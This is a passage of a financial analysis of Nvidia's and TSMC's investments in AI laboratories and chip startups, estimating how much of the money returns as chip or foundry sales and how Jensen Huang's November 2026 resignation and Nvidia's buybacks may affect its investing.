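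Huang argued in Nvidia's August 2026 results that demand had also broadened. He said that a single laboratory had been driving data centre construction a year earlier, and that several were now growing in parallel. This is a fair description of the industry, but a weak answer to the criticism, because Nvidia owns shares in some of those laboratories.

The laboratories' revenue from customers is better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, payments from people and companies using Anthropic's models covered about 97% of its operating costs, and would have covered most of its computing without any investor. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also pay for much of their equipment with profits from other businesses. The concern is more serious for young cloud companies with heavy debts, which may depend on Nvidia as a supplier, a shareholder and a tenant.

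Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October. It could survive if every share it bought in the previous nine months became worthless, because the loss would be less than that one quarter's profit. A slump that bad would hurt Nvidia far more through lost chip sales.

### What returns to TSMC

When TSMC invests in an AI laboratory, much less of the money comes back to it than comes back to Nvidia when it does the same. Suppose TSMC invests $1 billion and the laboratory again spends $600 million on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia spends about $150 million of that on production, and TSMC might get half, or $75 million. If two thirds of that is gross profit, TSMC earns $50 million, compared with $450 million for Nvidia in the first example.

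TSMC is therefore less protected than Nvidia if the laboratory fails. Its net loss would be about $950 million on each $1 billion, compared with Nvidia's $550 million. But it has much less reason to make a bad investment just to increase its sales.

The startups that TSMC's new fund may back will often pay TSMC directly. In the earlier example of a startup with an $85 million budget, about 19% went to the foundry for the test run and tape-out. If TSMC invested the full $500 million in such startups and they spent it in the same proportions, about $95 million would return as revenue. TSMC takes in that much in less than five hours, so the fund could not noticeably inflate its sales. A supplier that spends TSMC's investment on a factory sends little or none of it back, because TSMC is the supplier's customer.

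TSMC has the same double exposure as Nvidia, but the amounts are much smaller. If TSMC spent and lost the full $1.5 billion that its board approved in November, including its stakes in the two AI laboratories, that would equal about six days of its profit. Nvidia spent about 81 days of its profit on the shares it bought in nine months.

TSMC may have more at stake in Nvidia's investments than in its own. If $35 billion of Nvidia's money returned as chip sales, with the same split, TSMC's part would be about $4.4 billion, nearly three times the limit on all three of TSMC's own investments. If Nvidia stopped funding its customers and nobody else replaced the money, TSMC could lose those orders even though it never owned shares in the companies involved.

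### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the new board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the resignation followed the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Huang said on 17 November that he was willing to return, but Jones said hours later that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

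Huang's departure could affect Nvidia's investing more than its chip sales. The analyst Nick Patience called him Nvidia's "ecosystem dealmaker" and argued that a chief financial officer could not easily take over that role. A founder who has known other chief executives for decades can agree to a large investment quickly, while an interim chief executive may not want to commit a successor to one.

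Nvidia has continued to invest so far. It paid its $10 billion for Anthropic shares about a week after Huang left, having first promised the investment a year earlier. On the 17 November earnings call, Kress said that suppliers might need capital to expand and that helping them was "a very great use" of Nvidia's money. She was more cautious about financing customers' data centres, which she said took a lot of work to assess. Kisner expects her to continue Huang's approach but be slightly more conservative.

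Nvidia's plans to buy back its own shares could leave less money for stakes in other companies. Kress said the company intended to use its remaining $227.3 billion of authorised buybacks by the end of its fiscal year in January 2028. That is about $45 billion a quarter, roughly double the recent rate. If profit stayed at its latest quarterly level, the buybacks and about $6 billion in dividends would leave only $14 billion a quarter, and Nvidia has been spending about $19 billion a quarter on other companies' shares. Nvidia can afford both the buybacks and the stakes if profit grows as fast as it expects, but it may have to choose between them if growth disappoints.

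Parekh's suggestion that TSMC is filling Huang's role does not fit the dates well. TSMC's board approved its investments on 10 November, two days before Huang resigned. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scandal that had lasted two weeks, so TSMC's directors may have known that he was in trouble. But Patience points out that Nvidia's board had said only days earlier that he would carry on. TSMC would have had to prepare three investments, including one timed to Anthropic's listing, before Huang had left.

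Kevin Zhang gave his interview about the new fund the day after Huang resigned, so the resignation may have affected how journalists understood the plan, though it is much less likely to have affected the plan itself. Kress said TSMC's leaders visited Nvidia's offices in the week of the earnings call, but a supplier has good reason to visit its largest customer after a sudden change of chief executive.

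Nvidia was also still investing, so there was no obvious gap for the new fund to fill. If Nvidia cut its spending on stakes by a tenth, the market would lose about $8 billion a year, 16 times the fund's whole budget. TSMC could be more useful to startups whose chips would compete with Nvidia's, because they may not want Nvidia to see their plans. But those startups already needed a different investor while Huang was still in charge.
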